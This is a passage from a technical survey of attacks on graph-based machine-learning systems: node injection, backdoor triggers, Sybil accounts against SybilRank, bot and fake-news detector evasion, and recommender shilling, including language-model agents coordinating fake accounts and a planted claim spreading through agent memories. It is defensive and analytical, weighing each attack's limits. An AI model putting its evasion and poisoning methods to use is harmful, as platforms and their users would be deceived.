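| Cora-ML | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| PubMed | 0.856 | 0.824 | 0.690 | 0.770 |

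With 10 per cent more nodes, random placement did roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the damage, so much of the effect came from the quantity of false data. That quantity would be hard to reach on a large platform, since one per cent of VK's friendship graph is almost two million accounts. But NIPA is designed to lower accuracy everywhere, and an attacker with a single target would need far fewer accounts.

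NIPA also lets the attacker choose the training labels for his fake nodes. On a real platform, moderators or automated rules assign those labels, so he would have to make his accounts behave in ways that get them the labels he wants.

In theory, new accounts can do at least as much harm as forged links. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove this for a simplified network without the non-linear function in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. Suppose an attacker wants to forge a friendship between Tara and a known spammer. He can instead create an account, link it to both of them, and write its profile so that it has the same effect on Tara's classification. He can then adjust the profile to do more damage, which a forged link wouldn't allow. This comparison favors the attacker because it counts the new account as one change, although both Tara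 and the spammer have to accept it.

The freedom to write any profile also makes the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues measure a node's homophily as the cosine similarity between its own features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. As the attack improves the false profile, the profile becomes less like the target's, and the target's homophily falls. A defender can then protect the model by making it ignore links between nodes that are too dissimilar.

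On the Cora citation graph, this simple defence nearly cancelled the attacks' effect. Accuracy was about 86 per cent without an attack, and the best homophily-based model still scored about 83 per cent against each of five injection methods.

Chen and colleagues then changed the attack's objective to reward keeping each false node similar to its neighbours, as well as causing errors. Against the same kind of defence, accuracy now fell to between 42 and 57 per cent. A model that ignored links scored about 62 per cent, so using the graph now reduced accuracy. However, an attack that has to preserve homophily does somewhat less damage to an undefended model.

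### Turning numbers into text

Most injection experiments have let the attacker choose a false node's features directly. Real attackers write text, which the platform converts into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker in an experiment may therefore find a list that works very well but that no text would produce.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, measured how much this matters. They attacked trained graph convolutional networks on three citation graphs, first with optimised lists of numbers and then with actual text. On Cora, the results were as follows:

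| What the attacker added | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| Papers with optimised numbers | 31% |
| Papers with text reconstructed from those numbers | 66–77% |
| Papers that a language model wrote from a prompt | 81–86% |

Lei and colleagues used a program to turn the attack's embeddings back into text. When they embedded that text again, the result was often far from the intended embedding, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.14. Adding Chen and colleagues' reward for similarity kept the embeddings closer to those of ordinary text and raised the average similarity to 0.67, but the text was still incoherent, and a human reader would have noticed.

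The papers in the last row were readable and did little harm. GPT-3.5 wrote them, following instructions to cover something unlike the neighbouring papers, an unrelated subject such as sport, or several of the graph's topics at once. With readable text, the attack caused a drop of between one and six percentage points, compared with 56 when the attacker could choose the numbers freely.

A compromise worked better against models that represent a text by recording which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The attack chooses a set of these words, and a language model writes a passage that includes them and avoids the rest of the vocabulary. This lowered accuracy on Cora from 86 to about 48 per cent. However, the attacker had to know how the platform would represent the text. When Lei and colleagues passed the same passages through a different embedding method, the model still classified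 78 per cent of papers correctly. The language model also left out more of the required words as the list grew longer, which limits the method.

These results cast doubt on a good deal of earlier work on citation graphs, where the attacker could pick any numbers within a permitted range. They matter less for features that a user can set precisely, such as an account's posting rate.

### Language models as writers

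By 2025, researchers were using language models to search for effective text as well as write it. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on two graphs of Amazon products, one of history books and one of fitness items, which link products that people often bought or viewed together. For each target, their method prompts GPT-4o mini for several product descriptions that fit the shop's categories but differ from the target. It picks the description least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours, and adds it as a new item with a single link. In the indirect version, that link can't go to the target.

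The next table shows how often five false items made a graph convolutional network misclassify a target it had classified correctly. For comparison, Lyu and colleagues also had the language model write random descriptions on the right subject.

| Graph | Direct, chosen text | Direct, random text | Indirect, chosen text | Indirect, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History books | 25% | 26% | 19% | 18% |
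| Fitness items | 73% | 33% | 32% | 22% |

Lei and colleagues' word-based method reached only 17 per cent on the books and 9 per cent on the fitness items in the same direct test, so the newer method is clearly better. Its advantage over random text is less consistent, and on the books there was almost none. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the longer descriptions allowed for books let even random text stray far from the target. The fitness graph also has fewer than half as many links per item, so each false item probably has more influence there.

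The indirect results matter most for a target whose own links the attacker can't change. Even on the fitness items, success fell by more than half when the attacker couldn't link to the target. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones might write more effective text, but that wouldn't remove the dilution that weakens indirect attacks.

Lyu and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, and the attacker knows the correct class of only a few items but can still see the graph. Assuming access to the graph is reasonable for citations and perhaps for product recommendations, but much less so for payments.

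In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2025) attack graph models that use a language model to produce their embeddings. They found that changing text alone usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 per cent, so their method chooses links and text together. It uses no surrogate model. It starts with random plans for a new node, each with a set of links and a way of generating the text. It scores each plan by how much the plan reduces the model's confidence and how central the new node would be in the graph. It then combines parts of the best plans, makes random changes, and repeats.

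This method reportedly beat 12 other attacks across five datasets and two models. But to score a plan, the attacker needs the model's outputs with the trial node in the graph. An outsider would probably have to create real accounts for these trials, and a platform could notice them long before the final attack.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that has no visible effect until the attacker uses it. The attacker chooses a small pattern of nodes, called the trigger, such as three accounts that follow each other and have the same unusual phrase in their profiles. Before training, he attaches copies of the trigger to accounts that the training data labels as honest. If the pattern is rare elsewhere, the model learns to treat it as strong evidence of honesty. When he later attaches the trigger to a fraudulent account, the model classifies that account as honest.

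Suppose a platform trains on 10,000 labelled accounts and the attacker has attached his trigger to 50 honest ones. Only 0.5 per cent of the accounts have the trigger, but all of them are honest, so the model is likely to learn to treat the trigger as a sign of honesty. Accounts without the trigger still get normal results, so an operator who tests the model on ordinary accounts would see little or no loss of accuracy. The same test would show the damage done by NIPA.

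Because of message passing, a trigger can affect a target it isn't directly linked to, as long as it is within the target's receptive field. The attack in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, for instance, reaches its targets through shared intermediaries. Getting the trigger into the training data next to the right labels is the difficult part. Where human reviewers assign the labels, the attacker needs accounts that pass review and then enter the training set, and may be unable to find out whether they did.

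### Would anyone notice?

Researchers often call an attack unnoticeable if certain statistics of the graph barely change, so the label depends on which statistics they check. Nettack checks the distribution of degrees, while Sun and colleagues compared five properties of the graph before and after their attack, NIPA. When NIPA added 10 per cent more nodes to PubMed, the exponent describing the degree distribution moved only from 2.176 to 2.169, but the number of triangles (three nodes that all link to each other) rose by 19 per cent. An operator who watched only the degrees would have missed the attack, which lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

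Even the triangles might not have looked suspicious on a social network, where new friendships create them every day. All five statistics also describe only the links, not the nodes' contents. NIPA gave each false paper the features of an average paper plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature records only whether a word is present, noise of that size would expose the false papers immediately.

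Checks on content also have gaps. Lei and colleagues omitted a limit on added words like Nettack's from their attack, because so many pairs of words occur together somewhere in the data that the limit ruled out very little.

They also calculated how much a homophily check allows. Suppose the target's text contains k words from the vocabulary, the false text may contain m, and the cosine similarity between the two must exceed c. The number of words that the attacker can take from other classes is then at most

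m − c√(mk), rounded down

With 25 words in each text and a similarity threshold of 0.1, an attacker needs only three words in common with the target and can take the other 22 from other classes. A higher threshold would allow fewer words from other classes, but it would also remove links between genuine accounts that have little in common.

Homophily is an even less reliable sign of an attack when the attacker uses real people's accounts. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) describes an experiment in which the added nodes were other genuine users with their data unchanged. Homophily didn't fall significantly, and no altered graph had lower homophily than the graphs in the training data. For some models, larger attacks raised it. A hijacked account would look similarly normal on this measure if the hijacker didn't change its profile.

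A platform has other evidence, most of which is missing from a citation dataset. To find rewritten links, it could check whether each stored friendship has a matching request and acceptance, or whether each payment has a matching settlement. A forged link would lack these records unless the intruder had forged them too. Logins from new devices and sudden changes in whom an account contacts are useful signs of hijacking. Accounts created by an attacker may share devices or registration times, and strangers may refuse many of their requests. Refused requests create no edges, so statistics computed from the finished graph cannot include them.

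Changes to text don't affect any statistics about links, so to detect them the platform would need the history of edits and, in some cases, a person to read the edited text. To find a backdoor, it would have to search for small patterns that recur around labelled accounts, and know who or what assigned each label.

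## False accounts and the links that make them count

Anyone who can get through registration can open a hundred accounts and fill them with any content, but a graph model passes their data to a target only along links. When one operator runs many false accounts, researchers call them Sybil accounts. They call a link between a false account and a genuine one an attack edge. In the earlier example of the target T and its friend B, each of the k links to B was an attack edge, and the attack's success depended on how many the attacker could get.

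### Cheap links and scarce ones

The operator of 1,000 Sybil accounts can create all 499,500 possible friendships among them, because he controls both ends of every request, but a friendship with a genuine user needs that person's consent. The survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) gives this as the main reason to use the graph to detect false accounts. An operator can imitate a genuine profile and genuine posts, but he has little control over how his accounts are connected to real people.

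If most people refuse an attacker's requests to connect, the graph splits into a genuine region and a false one, with few attack edges between them. Many defences look for this sparse connection. They don't require information about how many false accounts there are, what the accounts post or how they link to each other.

The argument applies to friendships that both sides have to accept. On a platform where anyone can follow anyone, a false account can follow as many genuine users as the rate limits allow, and only links from genuine users to false accounts are scarce.

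### How SybilRank spreads trust

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, turned this idea into a system called SybilRank and tried it at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. SybilRank doesn't decide which accounts are false. It ranks them, so that human inspectors can start with the most suspicious. It works as follows:

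1. Staff check a few accounts by hand, and the ones that prove genuine become seeds. SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. Every other account starts with none.
2. Each account splits its trust equally among its friends, then adds up what its friends have sent it.
3. The splitting and adding stops after a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts.
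4. SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.
5. Staff inspect samples from the bottom of the list upwards, to find out how far up it is worth checking every account.

Step 2 in symbols, with T_i(v) for the trust of account v after i steps and deg(u) for the number of friends u has, is

T_i(v) = sum of T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u) over every friend u of v

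This is close to a round of message passing with no features and no trained parameters. It also describes a random walk, as in the earlier measure of influence. An account's share of the trust is the probability that a walker who starts at a seed is at that account after i steps.

The walk must stop early. If it went on long enough, every account's trust would be proportional to its number of friends, and dividing by that number would give every account the same score. A short walk that starts among genuine users will probably end among them, because it has few chances to cross an attack edge.

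Suppose four genuine accounts, A, B, C and D, are all friends with each other, and so are four false ones, W, X, Y and Z. The only attack edge joins D to W. A is the seed, with 1,000 units of trust, and the walk lasts three steps.

| Account | Friends | Trust after three steps | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 185 | 62 |
| B and C, each | 3 | 222 | 74 |
| D | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| W | 4 | 56 | 14 |
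| X, Y and Z, each | 3 | 21 | 7 |

All four false accounts finish well below the genuine ones. After a very long walk, all eight would have about 38 units per friend.

If each false account befriends a different genuine one, there are four attack edges instead of one. After three steps, the false account that befriended A has 39 units per friend, the same as B, C and D. The other three false accounts have 23, the same as A. A false account therefore ties for the top of the ranking, and A, the genuine seed, ties for the bottom.

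SybilRank divides each account's score by its number of friends, so an attacker gains nothing by linking his false accounts to each other. EigenTrust, an older method, doesn't make this correction, so an attacker can raise chosen accounts in the ranking by linking his other accounts to them. When Cao and colleagues added links among their simulated false accounts, EigenTrust became less accurate and SybilRank became more accurate, because links to real accounts then made up a smaller share of the false accounts' links.

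### What the bound promises

Cao and colleagues prove that if an attacker has g attack edges in a network of n accounts, the number of false accounts that rank above genuine ones is at most on the order of g × log n, or log n for each attack edge. With 11 million accounts, log n is about 23 if the logarithm is to base 2. The proof leaves a constant factor unspecified, so the true limit could be some multiple of that. The limit barely depends on how many false accounts the attacker registers. He gains almost nothing by adding another 100,000 unless more genuine users also befriend his accounts.

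The proof assumes that the attack edges connect to genuine users at random. It also assumes that the genuine region is fast mixing, which means that after about log n steps, a random walk's position is nearly independent of where it began.

Neither assumption is safe. An attacker who can guess which accounts are seeds may befriend people close to them, so that trust reaches the false accounts within the first few steps. SybilRank became less accurate in simulations of this attack, though it held up better than its rivals. Measurements also show that some real social networks mix more slowly than the theory assumes, so genuine users in a remote community may receive little trust and look false. To counter this, SybilRank places seeds in every large community.

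The simulations also suggest how few attack edges are needed to do harm. Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 false accounts to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three false accounts, a random genuine account ranked above a random false one only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

The team ran SybilRank on Tuenti's friendship graph from August 2011, which had 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were false. Higher in the ranking, they checked 100 random accounts in each block of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were false, as were about 90 per cent of the lowest 200,000.

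Tuenti had been looking for false accounts by inspecting those that users reported, but only about 5 per cent of the reported accounts were false. The team estimated that staff would need about 570 hours to check the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and about 10,300 hours to find as many false accounts through reports.

Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of false accounts dropped abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to about 10 per cent. Cao and colleagues attributed this to false accounts that had made many genuine friends. They had an estimate of how many such accounts SybilRank missed across the whole network, but Tuenti's confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing it. The trial therefore shows that nearly all the lowest-ranked accounts were false, but not what proportion of Tuenti's false accounts ranked that low.

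Tuenti was also a favourable place for the test. People could join only by invitation, so every false account had at least one link, to whoever invited it. Before running SybilRank, the team also set aside very new accounts, which have few friends whether they are genuine or not, and removed links from accounts with an extremely large number of friends.

### Are genuine friends really scarce?

In the same year, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) tested the assumption directly in *The Socialbot Network*. They ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, with approval from their university's ethics board. Facebook had 750 million users at the time. The site and its users have changed a good deal since, so the acceptance rates are not a guide to the present.

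The bots first sent requests to 5,053 people picked at random, and 976 of them, or 19.3 per cent, accepted. The rate was 22.3 per cent for bots with female profiles and 15.9 per cent for those with male ones. Over the next six weeks the bots approached 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, with whom they now had at least one friend in common. The paper gives the acceptance rate in this round as 54.6 per cent, but its total of 3,055 accepted requests across both rounds implies 59.1 per cent, which The Register (2011) also reported. Among people who had many friends in common with a bot, the rate reached about 80 per cent.

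| Round | Requests | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of those who accepted | 3,517 | 1,921 or 2,079 | 54.6% or 59.1% |

The 102 bots thus averaged 30 genuine friends each and needed fewer than three requests per friendship. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, SybilRank already performed poorly at 0.3 attack edges per false account. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since users in the simulated sample had about eight friends on average and Facebook users about 130, but that difference is too small to explain a hundredfold gap. The bots' attack edges also weren't random. Each accepted request made the next one nearby more likely to succeed, so an attacker has an easier task befriending one person's friends than befriending unconnected strangers.

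For a graph model, the reach of those friendships matters as much as their number. The people who accepted the bots' friend requests were friends with almost 1.09 million profiles in total. A detector with two rounds of message passing could have used a bot's data when scoring any of those profiles, although one bot among a contact's many friends would usually have had very little weight.

Before approaching anyone else, the bots befriended each other, because people are more inclined to accept someone who already has friends. They later dropped many of these links to avoid leaving an obvious cluster. They also posted random quotations as status updates. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bots, all apparently after users had flagged them as spam. In a pilot without the mutual friendships and the posts, it had blocked 14 of 15. The pilot was small and lacked both features, so the comparison doesn't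 show which of them helped.

Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that using a network like Facebook to detect Sybil accounts is ineffective. That conclusion is too broad, because SybilRank, which uses this method, found some 180,000 false accounts at Tuenti in the same year. Both results can be true if there are two kinds of false account. SybilRank's designers say they built it for large attacks with accounts that are easy to make and maintain, and it catches those but misses a hundred accounts that an operator maintains carefully.

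The false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, fit the assumption less well than Tuenti's. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied them at scale in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. Cao and colleagues, citing earlier results from that research, report that 70 per cent of the false accounts detected on Renren had no links to other false accounts. Such an account has no false region around it, so any links it has are attack edges and there is no narrow passage to find.

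Cao and Yang (2013), two of SybilRank's designers, accepted the objection in *SybilFence*. They write that false accounts may still evade such defences by soliciting many links to real users, and propose adding users' negative feedback to the graph. *Integro*, another system tested at Tuenti, instead uses people's activity to predict which of them are likely to accept a link from a false account. It then gives all of those people's links a low weight, so that less trust flows through them.

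Boshmaf (2016) reports that this made detection at Tuenti up to ten times as precise as SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100 per cent, so a tenfold gain is possible only where SybilRank's precision was 10 per cent or lower. The improvement must therefore have come from higher up the ranking than the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank already handled well, where the well-connected false accounts would be.

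Rejected friend requests also help identify false accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system that classifies new Facebook accounts by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. It scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even for users who had sent only a few requests. SybilEdge can assess the accounts that SybilRank had to leave out, and can detect false ones before they build up the friendships that would protect them.

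The case for scarcity has always depended on cost, which language models change. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note that an operator can now generate realistic pictures, biographies and posts for each account. It should therefore be cheaper to run many thousands of accounts with the care that once went into a hundred. Better writing may not make people more likely to accept a request, though. The bots of 2011 did well with random quotations, so the people who accepted their requests probably paid more attention to the photograph and the mutual friends.

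### Hiding one false account behind another

Newer detectors learn from labelled examples and combine the graph with each account's profile and posts. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) attacked four such detectors in *My Brother Helps Me*, all based on GNNs and built to find automated accounts on Twitter. The target is a bot that the attacker already runs and the detector might catch. The attacker adds one new account with one follow link, either to the bot or to one of its neighbours. Both the bot and the new account have to pass as human.

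The attacker can't see the detector, so he trains a surrogate model on public profiles and follow lists. The surrogate is a GNN with separate parameters for each type of link. A second network takes the surrogate's parameters, the bot's representation and the average representation of the bot's neighbours, and produces a representation for the new account. A third network chooses where to link the new account. The last step converts the representation into a profile, with numbers such as the account's age and the length of its name.

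Wang and colleagues restricted the profile to values that an operator could easily obtain. The new account has no followers and is at most 100 days old. It also has no description or posts, because the researchers found text too hard to recover from a representation. The link is a follow, so nobody has to accept it.

They tested the attack on Cresci-2015, a set of about 5,300 accounts, and on five subgraphs of roughly 50,000 accounts each from the newer TwiBot-22. The detectors in the table are a graph convolutional network (GCN), two designs for graphs with several types of link (HGT and Simple-HGN), and a relational network (R-GCN) that resembles the surrogate. The last column gives the result when the new account received a copy of the bot's representation.

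| Detector | Bot passes, Cresci-2015 | Bot passes, TwiBot-22 | New account flagged, TwiBot-22 | Bot passes with a copied account, TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7% | 94.0% | 2.7% | 86.0% |
| HGT | 94.8% | 89.4% | 5.4% | 84.4% |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7% | 74.9% | 7.4% | 74.1% |
| R-GCN | 95.7% | 73.7% | 12.9% | 74.9% |

These rates may overstate the attack's effect. An attack counts as a success whenever the detector classes the bot as human afterwards, even if it would have missed that bot anyway, and the paper doesn't report how many bots passed before the attack. Bots make up only about 9 per cent of each TwiBot-22 subgraph, and a detector trained on so few may well miss many of them.

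The results with copied accounts strengthen this suspicion. Against Simple-HGN and R-GCN, a designed companion helped the bot no more than a copy of the bot did. Linking the companion to a random nearby account instead of the chosen one also made little difference. The design did clearly protect the companion itself, whereas detectors flagged between 27 and 39 per cent of the copies.

A real platform would also have reason to suspect the new account because, under the experiment's constraints, its profile can show that it follows up to 5,000 people while the graph contains only one link from it. An operator who compared the two would notice the mismatch at once. To make the profile accurate, an attacker would have to add thousands of links, and the experiment didn't measure their effect.

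### Sharing a news item to change its verdict

False accounts can also change how a platform judges content they didn't write. Some false-news detectors use data on who shared a story and how it spread, on the theory that false stories attract different people and spread differently from true ones. An attacker can add to that data by having false accounts share the story, which needs no one's permission.

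Fake news detectors build different graphs from the same record of shares, which makes the attacker's task harder. One detector links users to the items they shared, another links two items if the same people shared both, and others draw a tree with the item at the root and each share as a branch. Links that mislead one detector may have no effect on another. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents GAFSI, an attack that plans shares rather than links and lets each detector turn them into a graph.

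GAFSI first chooses which of the attacker's accounts to use. A surrogate trained on trees of shares estimates which user characteristics push the item towards the wrong verdict, and the attack discards accounts that lack them. A second surrogate, trained on the graph of users and items, picks the most influential remaining accounts one at a time. Each chosen account makes one post, which shares either the item itself or somebody else's post about it. GAFSI selects which of these to share and copies the new post's text from an existing one.

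This evasion attack adds as many posts as there were people who had already shared the item, so an item with 40 sharers gets 40 more posts. The table shows the proportion of items that detectors misjudged on Gossipcop, the larger of two datasets. For the columns marked "random", the researchers added the same number of posts, without text, from random accounts.

| Graph the detector builds | False items: before, random, GAFSI | Genuine items: before, random, GAFSI |
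|---|---|---|
| Users and the items they share | 2%, 1%, 57% | 8%, 15%, 100% |
| Items with sharers in common | 7%, 6%, 78% | 4%, 13%, 24% |
| Tree of shares, described by users' past posts | 2%, 2%, 85% | 5%, 6%, 84% |
| Two-way tree, described by the text of the shares | 4%, 5%, 63% | 5%, 7%, 78% |

Zhu and colleagues report the error rates before the attack, so their results are much easier to interpret than those for the Twitter bots. Doubling the number of sharers had little effect by itself. The choice of accounts and text caused nearly all of the damage.

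An attack built only for the graph of users and items scored 77 per cent on false items in that graph, compared with 57 per cent for GAFSI. It scored only 6 per cent against the tree described by users' past posts. An attacker who doesn't know which graph a platform uses would do better with GAFSI.

The text of the added posts made a large difference to some detectors. In a separate test on the smaller dataset, Politifact, the two-way tree misjudged 14 per cent of items when the added posts were empty, 20 per cent when they repeated random existing posts, and 91 per cent when GAFSI chose what to repeat. On Gossipcop, choosing the text sometimes made only a slight difference. One of the tree-based detectors misjudged 20 per cent of items with random text and 27 per cent with chosen text.

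The attack can be used to get genuine reporting labelled false as well as to protect a hoax, and could do as much harm either way. Most of the attack is direct under the definitions used here, because sharing an item adds a link to it. If an account shares another person's post instead, the false post is two links from the item in the tree, so the attack on that detector is indirect.

Its budget is generous, since an attacker would need 50,000 accounts for an item that 50,000 people have shared. New accounts would hardly work, because GAFSI chooses accounts by their past posts, and two of the four graphs in the table also describe users by their past posts. The attack also succeeded less often as the number of existing sharers rose, even though the budget rose too. Items with few sharers are therefore the easiest to attack, and platforms may have to judge many items at that stage, before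 they spread.

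## Manipulating recommendations through false engagement

Fake accounts that share a news item can change how a detector classifies it. They can also change who sees an item, because a recommender treats each click, purchase or rating as a link between a user and an item. An account that interacts with two items connects their audiences, and on most services it can do this without anyone's consent.

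### How false visitors connect two audiences

Suppose a shop's page for a kettle recommends the three products that share the most visitors with it. Of the kettle's 1,000 visitors, 60 also viewed a teapot, 50 a toaster and 40 a water filter. A seller wants the page to recommend his mug, which nobody has viewed yet, so he uses 41 fake accounts to view the kettle and then the mug. The mug now shares 41 visitors with the kettle, one more than the water filter, and replaces it in the recommendations. Customers who open the kettle's page then see the mug, even if they have never dealt with the seller or his accounts.

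In the graph of users and items, a path now runs from Anna to the kettle, then to a false user, then to the mug. A graph-based recommender usually computes one representation for Anna and another for the mug, and recommends the mug if the two are similar. The mug is three links from Anna, so its data can't reach her representation in two rounds of message passing. But the kettle is one link from Anna and two from the mug, so its data enters both representations and makes them more alike.

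How many false users the seller needs depends on how the shop ranks products. Many recommenders adjust for popularity, for example by dividing the number of shared visitors by √(visitors to the kettle × visitors to the other product). Others use random walks, which start at the kettle, move to one of its visitors at random, then move to one of the products that visitor has looked at. For the table, the teapot has 900 total visitors, the toaster 2,000 and the filter 160, and each genuine visitor has looked at 20 products.

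| How the shop ranks products | False users needed to reach the top three |
|---|---|
| Number of shared visitors | 41 |
| Shared visitors, adjusted for popularity | 2 |
| Random walk, when each false user looks at 2 products | 5 |
| Random walk, when each false user looks at 20 products | 41 |

The adjustment for popularity stops bestsellers from filling every page, but it also makes an obscure product very easy to promote, unless the shop ignores products with few visitors. In the random walk, half of the walkers that reach a false user with only two products go on to the mug, compared with one in 20 of those that reach a genuine visitor to the filter. But accounts that look at just two products are easy to spot. If the seller has each account look at 20 products to disguise it, he needs eight times as many accounts.

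### Profiles, co-visits and friendships

The seller's accounts created false co-visits, in which the same account visits two items that the attacker wants to connect. Shilling is a broader technique, in which the attacker feeds a recommender false user profiles to promote or demote an item. Each profile contains a history of ratings or purchases, and the recommender learns from all of it. In a simple version, the bandwagon attack, false users rate popular items as well as the promoted one. This connects the items in the same way as the kettle and the mug, but the extra ratings also affect what the model learns about users' tastes.

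Some recommenders also use friendships, on the theory that friends like similar things. Suppose a service bases half of a film's score for Tara on her own history and half on the share of her friends who liked it. If she has four friends who haven't seen the film and accepts a false friend who liked it, that share rises from zero to one in five, which adds 0.10 to the score. If she had 49 friends who hadn't seen it, the same false friend would add only 0.01.

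An attacker who sends Tara a false friend request has to persuade her to accept it, whereas anyone can visit a kettle's product page. But the attacker can choose whom to influence. A seller who uses false co-visits to promote a mug on the kettle's page can't target one person, because the mug appears to anyone who opens the page. The false co-visits add links to the mug and change what Tara sees, but they don't change her own links as a false friendship does.

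### Poisoning recommenders that use graphs

Researchers usually test shilling by adding false users to a public dataset, retraining the recommender and counting how many genuine users now get the promoted item in their top ten recommendations. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks this way. The table gives its results for unpopular items in three recommenders that pass messages over the graph of users and items. One is LightGCN, a simplified GNN, and the other two are newer designs.

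| Attack | LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | XSimGCL, MovieLens-1M | LightCCF, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| Random profiles | 0.50% | 0.22% | 0.12% |
| Bandwagon | 0.67% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| GSPAttack | 1.15% | 0.58% | 0.34% |
| TargetedAttack | 1.26% | 0.64% | 0.45% |
| CLeaR | 1.39% | 0.77% | 0.52% |
| AgentSA | 1.42% | 0.84% | 0.54% |

GSPAttack (2023) and TargetedAttack (2023) both target GNN recommenders. GSPAttack trains a surrogate model and uses it to generate fake users and their links. CLeaR (2024) is a white-box attack on recommenders that learn to give similar representations to slightly altered versions of the same data. AgentSA (2026) is a black-box attack in which a language model writes the fake users' profiles.

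The strongest attacks made the item six to eleven times as visible, but at least 98 per cent of genuine users still didn't see it in their top ten. Reaching an extra 1 per cent of a large shop's customers could be worth a good deal to a seller, but would be useless to someone who needs to reach one particular person. Random profiles alone roughly doubled the item's exposure, so some of the effect comes from more accounts having rated it.

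In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of false users from 0.5 to 3 per cent of all users, and their own attack became steadily more effective as the number rose. They don't say what percentage they used in the main comparison. Three per cent of a large platform's users would be millions of accounts, but an attacker who only wants to reach the audience of one product wouldn't need so many, as the kettle example shows. The experiments measure exposure across all users, so they can't show how few accounts that narrower attack would need.

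### False users run by language models

Language models can replace the training that older attacks require. AgentSA gives each false account its own agent (a language model that chooses actions) and rewrites the account's profile until it passes a check. AgentAttack, also from 2026, uses a language model to choose among profiles generated by older methods. The accounts in both attacks leave repeated patterns that detectors can find, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

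Their own system, AGAS, has one agent coordinate the false users as a group over up to 18 rounds:

1. The coordinator sees where the promoted item ranks in the recommendations shown to its own accounts, how many of their actions the service accepts, and how much their behaviour overlaps.
2. In the early rounds, some accounts rate the promoted item directly. If its rank improves, the coordinator assumes that the recommender learns a separate representation for each user and item. If not, it assumes that the recommender uses a graph.
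3. Against a graph-based recommender, the accounts look for bridge items, which people who like the promoted item also tend to rate. The kettle would be a bridge item for the mug. Rating these items creates two-link paths from the promoted item to a wider audience.
4. The coordinator gives each account a role for the round. It may explore, promote the item, rate ordinary items as camouflage or do nothing.
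5. If the item's rank stops improving or the accounts begin to look suspicious, the coordinator slows the campaign or replaces the riskiest accounts.

AGAS put an unpopular film in the top ten recommendations of 4.0 per cent of genuine users on MovieLens-100K, compared with 0.18 per cent without an attack and 1.36 per cent for AgentAttack. This test used a matrix factorisation recommender, which learns a list of numbers for each user and item without message passing. Nguyen and colleagues report that AGAS also outperformed competing attacks on graph-based recommenders. Removing the search for bridge items weakened AGAS more against two of these recommenders than against one without a graph, which fits the explanation of how the paths work.

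The size of the advantage is less certain. In another comparison, where all three methods used Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15 per cent of users and AgentAttack reached 3.52 per cent. The lead was similarly small with other language models. Much of the threefold advantage in the main comparison may therefore have come from something other than the coordination, such as a difference in the models or the data.

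Nguyen and colleagues also tested five detectors. One classified 92 per cent of accounts correctly against AgentAttack but only 38.5 per cent against AGAS, which is worse than random guessing. The detector's other scores imply that nearly half of the accounts it examined were false. Neither accuracy figure would apply to a real platform, because accuracy depends on the share of accounts that are false. If 3 per cent were false, a detector that cleared every account would be right 97 per cent of the time.

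AGAS is nominally a black-box attack, but its algorithm takes the complete table of genuine users' interactions as input and uses their ratings to find bridge items. An outsider could collect part of such a table from a site with public reviews, but could hardly collect private purchases or viewing histories. All the tests used public datasets, so the attack did not have to get past a company's registration checks or fraud team.

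Speed may be the more important change. AGAS took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) to get an item into the top ten, while some older methods needed hours of training for each campaign. Planning an attack this way takes little time or computation, but the attacker still has to obtain the accounts and keep them running.

### Recommenders made of agents

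In some experimental recommenders, language models are part of the system under attack. Each user and each item has an agent with a memory written in ordinary language. After Anna buys a pillow, a language model compares the purchase with what her agent had predicted and rewrites both memories. It might add to Anna's memory that she likes firm pillows, and to the pillow's memory that it suits people with back pain. When Boris later considers the pillow, his agent reads the pillow's memory, which may affect his agent's own memory.

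Information passes between users through the items they share, as in message passing, but the system has no fixed receptive field. Each rewritten memory becomes an input for the next interaction, so a claim can spread further with every round.

Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virus Cascade*, measured how far a planted claim spreads. They put the claim in the memory of one artificial user, let that user take part in a single round, removed the user, and ran four more rounds with 100 ordinary users. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the same purchases but without the claim.

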